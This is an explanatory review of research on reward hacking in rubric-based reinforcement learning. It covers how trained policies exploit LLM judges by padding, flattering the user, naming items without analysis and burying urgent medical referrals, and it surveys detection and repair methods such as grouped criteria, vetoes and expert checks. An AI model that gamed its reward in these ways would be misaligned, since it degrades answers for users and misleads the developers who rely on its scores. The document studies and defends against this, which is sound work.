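
If an LLM judge misreads one criterion in twenty, a benchmark's ranking may hardly change, but a policy trained on that judge's scores can learn to trigger the misreading in every answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish grading a fixed set of answers, where errors mostly add noise, from training, where a systematic error becomes a target for optimization.

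*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Random grading errors tend to cancel out over many answers, but the policy can raise its score by doing more of what the grader consistently overrates. It could write longer answers, flatter the user, or assure the reader that it has covered every risk. Raising the score in ways that don't improve the work is usually called reward hacking.

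Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, including Gunjal, measured this exploitation directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, a panel of three leading models graded the trained model's answers on the same rubrics. If the training judge's score rises and the panel's doesn't, the trained model is probably exploiting the judge.

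| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Medical verdicts that match the panel's majority | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Newly credited medical criteria that the whole panel rejects | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| Newly credited science criteria that the whole panel rejects | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. In the medical run, HealthBench scores peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, HealthBench scores were still rising at the end. This makes it more likely that some of the gain in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which also used GPT-4o-mini as its judge, was not real.

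The rejection rates may exaggerate how much the policy was exploiting GPT-4o-mini. A judge whose verdicts vary at random will also newly credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet. As real improvements run out, these errors make up a growing share of new credits, even if the policy hasn't learned to exploit the judge. But random errors wouldn't explain why the training score kept rising when the panel's score didn't, or why HealthBench scores fell.

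Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three types of roughly equal size. With invented examples from the ibuprofen question, they are:

- **Part of a requirement (36%).** The criterion requires a safer painkiller and its maximum dose, and the judge accepts a reply that gives only the painkiller.
- **Something unstated (35%).** The reply calls ibuprofen "not ideal", and the judge infers a warning about bleeding.
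- **The right topic but not the right claim (29%).** The reply says that medicines can interact, and the judge accepts this as a warning about these two drugs.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. A better judge therefore makes fewer of these errors, but of the same kinds. Rubric writers can address the first type by splitting combined criteria. For the other types, they can require the judge to quote the passage that makes the exact claim.

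### Programs and second judges

Yu and colleagues use programs to check as many criteria as possible. A language model extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or a number, and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model isn't given the correct value, because it might copy that value instead of extracting the one in the answer. An LLM judge grades the remaining criteria.

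They tested this on questions about images and hid the image from the judge so that it couldn't work out an answer the policy had failed to state. The trained models scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 tests than models trained only on whether the final answer was correct. Checks of the scoring also showed that bad answers were wrongly given credit less often.

The gains are modest, and these tasks have far more checkable content than a legal memo or a story, where the policy could still exploit the judge on most of the rubric.

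*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a different remedy, aimed at habits that please one particular judge. It removes some criteria at random at each training step, which should make it harder for the policy to tailor its answers to one list. This is less likely to help with a general bias, such as a preference for long answers, because that bias affects every criterion that remains. The paper also has a stronger judge from another model family grade the policy's answers every 20 steps, to measure how far the training judge overrates them.

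Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. As the policy learns what the rubric requires, the two probabilities move closer. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, they stopped converging midway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. GPT-4o-mini's own score gave no such signal. Developers can use this method to decide when to stop training, but not to detect omissions in the rubric.

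### Padding and unlisted qualities

A policy can also exploit a rubric that the judge applies correctly. When panel members saw the medical rubric, they preferred the answer from the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

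Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight went to criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to criteria for being correct or leaving something out. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the "include" criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell slightly. Answers also became longer and contained more false claims.

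*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an even larger reversal and attributes it to a different part of the process. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics. Its coverage score, based on HealthBench criteria for individual conversations, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The appropriateness score is based on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training and which cover points such as whether the reply states an emergency referral clearly.

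The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and met neither of the two consensus criteria for that case. One of them required that the reply not bury the referral in verbose text.

The researchers showed why by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed, in points out of 100. Naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Recommending a needless, risky test added only 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9. Paraphrasing alone changed the reward by about one point, so the last two effects are indistinguishable from noise. An answer that left out its most important advice but named an extra relevant disease without analysing it could therefore score about six points higher.

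### Repairing the sum

The same researchers then changed one part of the training at a time:

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate verdicts | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Sum, with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups of the same criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
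| One overall score for the same rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly improved their appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain why appropriateness fell. A strong KL penalty restored appropriateness only by keeping the policy close to the untrained model, which also removed most of what the policy had learned.

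Grouping criteria worked better. If three criteria count only when an answer meets all of them, an isolated phrase that meets one earns no points. The last version also gave each group a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if the answer has a specified fault, such as delaying urgent care. This version did no better than asking the judge for one overall score, the method Gunjal and colleagues had already favoured. Developers may therefore prefer the single score unless they need separate verdicts to trace errors.

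*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that in medicine, summing the criterion scores does more damage than the criteria themselves. The table supports only part of this. Grouping the same criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, and using one overall score recovered 10.7, so more than 60% of the loss remained in both cases. The grouped criteria still didn't penalise burying the referral under other advice, so the missing criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise could account for much of the remaining loss.

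The damage also varied by field. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained model's writing almost every time. The researchers don't know why. Merely naming an item earned almost nothing under the writing rubrics, which removes the easiest way to exploit them. The result could also reflect a taste in prose that language models share, and testing that would require human readers.

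### Vetoes and ties

Yu and colleagues use a veto, or gate, which gives zero to any answer that fails an essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. In the worked example, a veto for omitting the bleeding warning would reduce reply 3's score to zero and lower its advantage from −0.39 to −1.43. The advantage of reply 4, which has the warning but little else, would rise from −1.18 to −0.29, so the policy would learn the warning first.

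But vetoes bring back the problem of ties. If the policy includes the warning in only one reply out of ten, all eight replies in a group will score zero 43% of the time, and the policy will learn nothing from those groups. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ran into the same problem when it merged all its groups of criteria into one, which left about two thirds of the answer groups with identical rewards. A developer could first train on example answers that contain the warning, so that the policy includes it often enough for the veto to be useful.

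### Changing the rubric during training

*CARE* (2026) likens a fixed rubric to a reward model that nobody updates, and proposes revising the criteria as the policy finds loopholes. For example, if replies start to bury referrals, the developer adds a criterion that penalises this. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. The two approaches can work together, since a careful review will catch vague wording but can't anticipate everything a policy will try. However, if a language model writes the new criteria, it can only add penalties for faults it recognises.

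Even with a complete rubric, a developer who looks only at the total score can miss a decline in some qualities. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some parts of the score fell while the total rose, because the policy favoured qualities with many criteria. If a rubric has twelve criteria on completeness and two on clarity, for example, a policy can raise its total by making answers more complete but less clear. To counter this, they compare answers separately on each quality, so that the number of criteria matters less. They also use overall preferences between answers to try to recover qualities that the rubric omits.

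### Fresh checks by experts

The evidence for these reversals comes from language-model judges. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agrees with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other, but its members could share a bias against long answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, physicians wrote the consensus criteria, but a language model applied them. Both reversals are large and appeared with several judges, so they are probably real. It is less certain how much physicians would mind the longer answers.

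A developer could find out in a small fraction of the time that expert grading takes. Suppose physicians compare 200 pairs of replies, one from the untrained model and one from the current policy, at each of six points in training. At ten minutes per pair, this takes 200 hours, compared with about 25,000 for grading a single training pass by hand. The preference measured at each point would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, small enough to detect a reversal like the one that Mahmoud and colleagues' panel found.

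The physicians should not see the rubric, because they might then reward the same listed items and overlook the same omissions. They should also compare replies to new prompts each time, so that the developer doesn't choose a version that happens to suit one set of questions. The first check has to come early, because *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that when its medical training was repeated, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.
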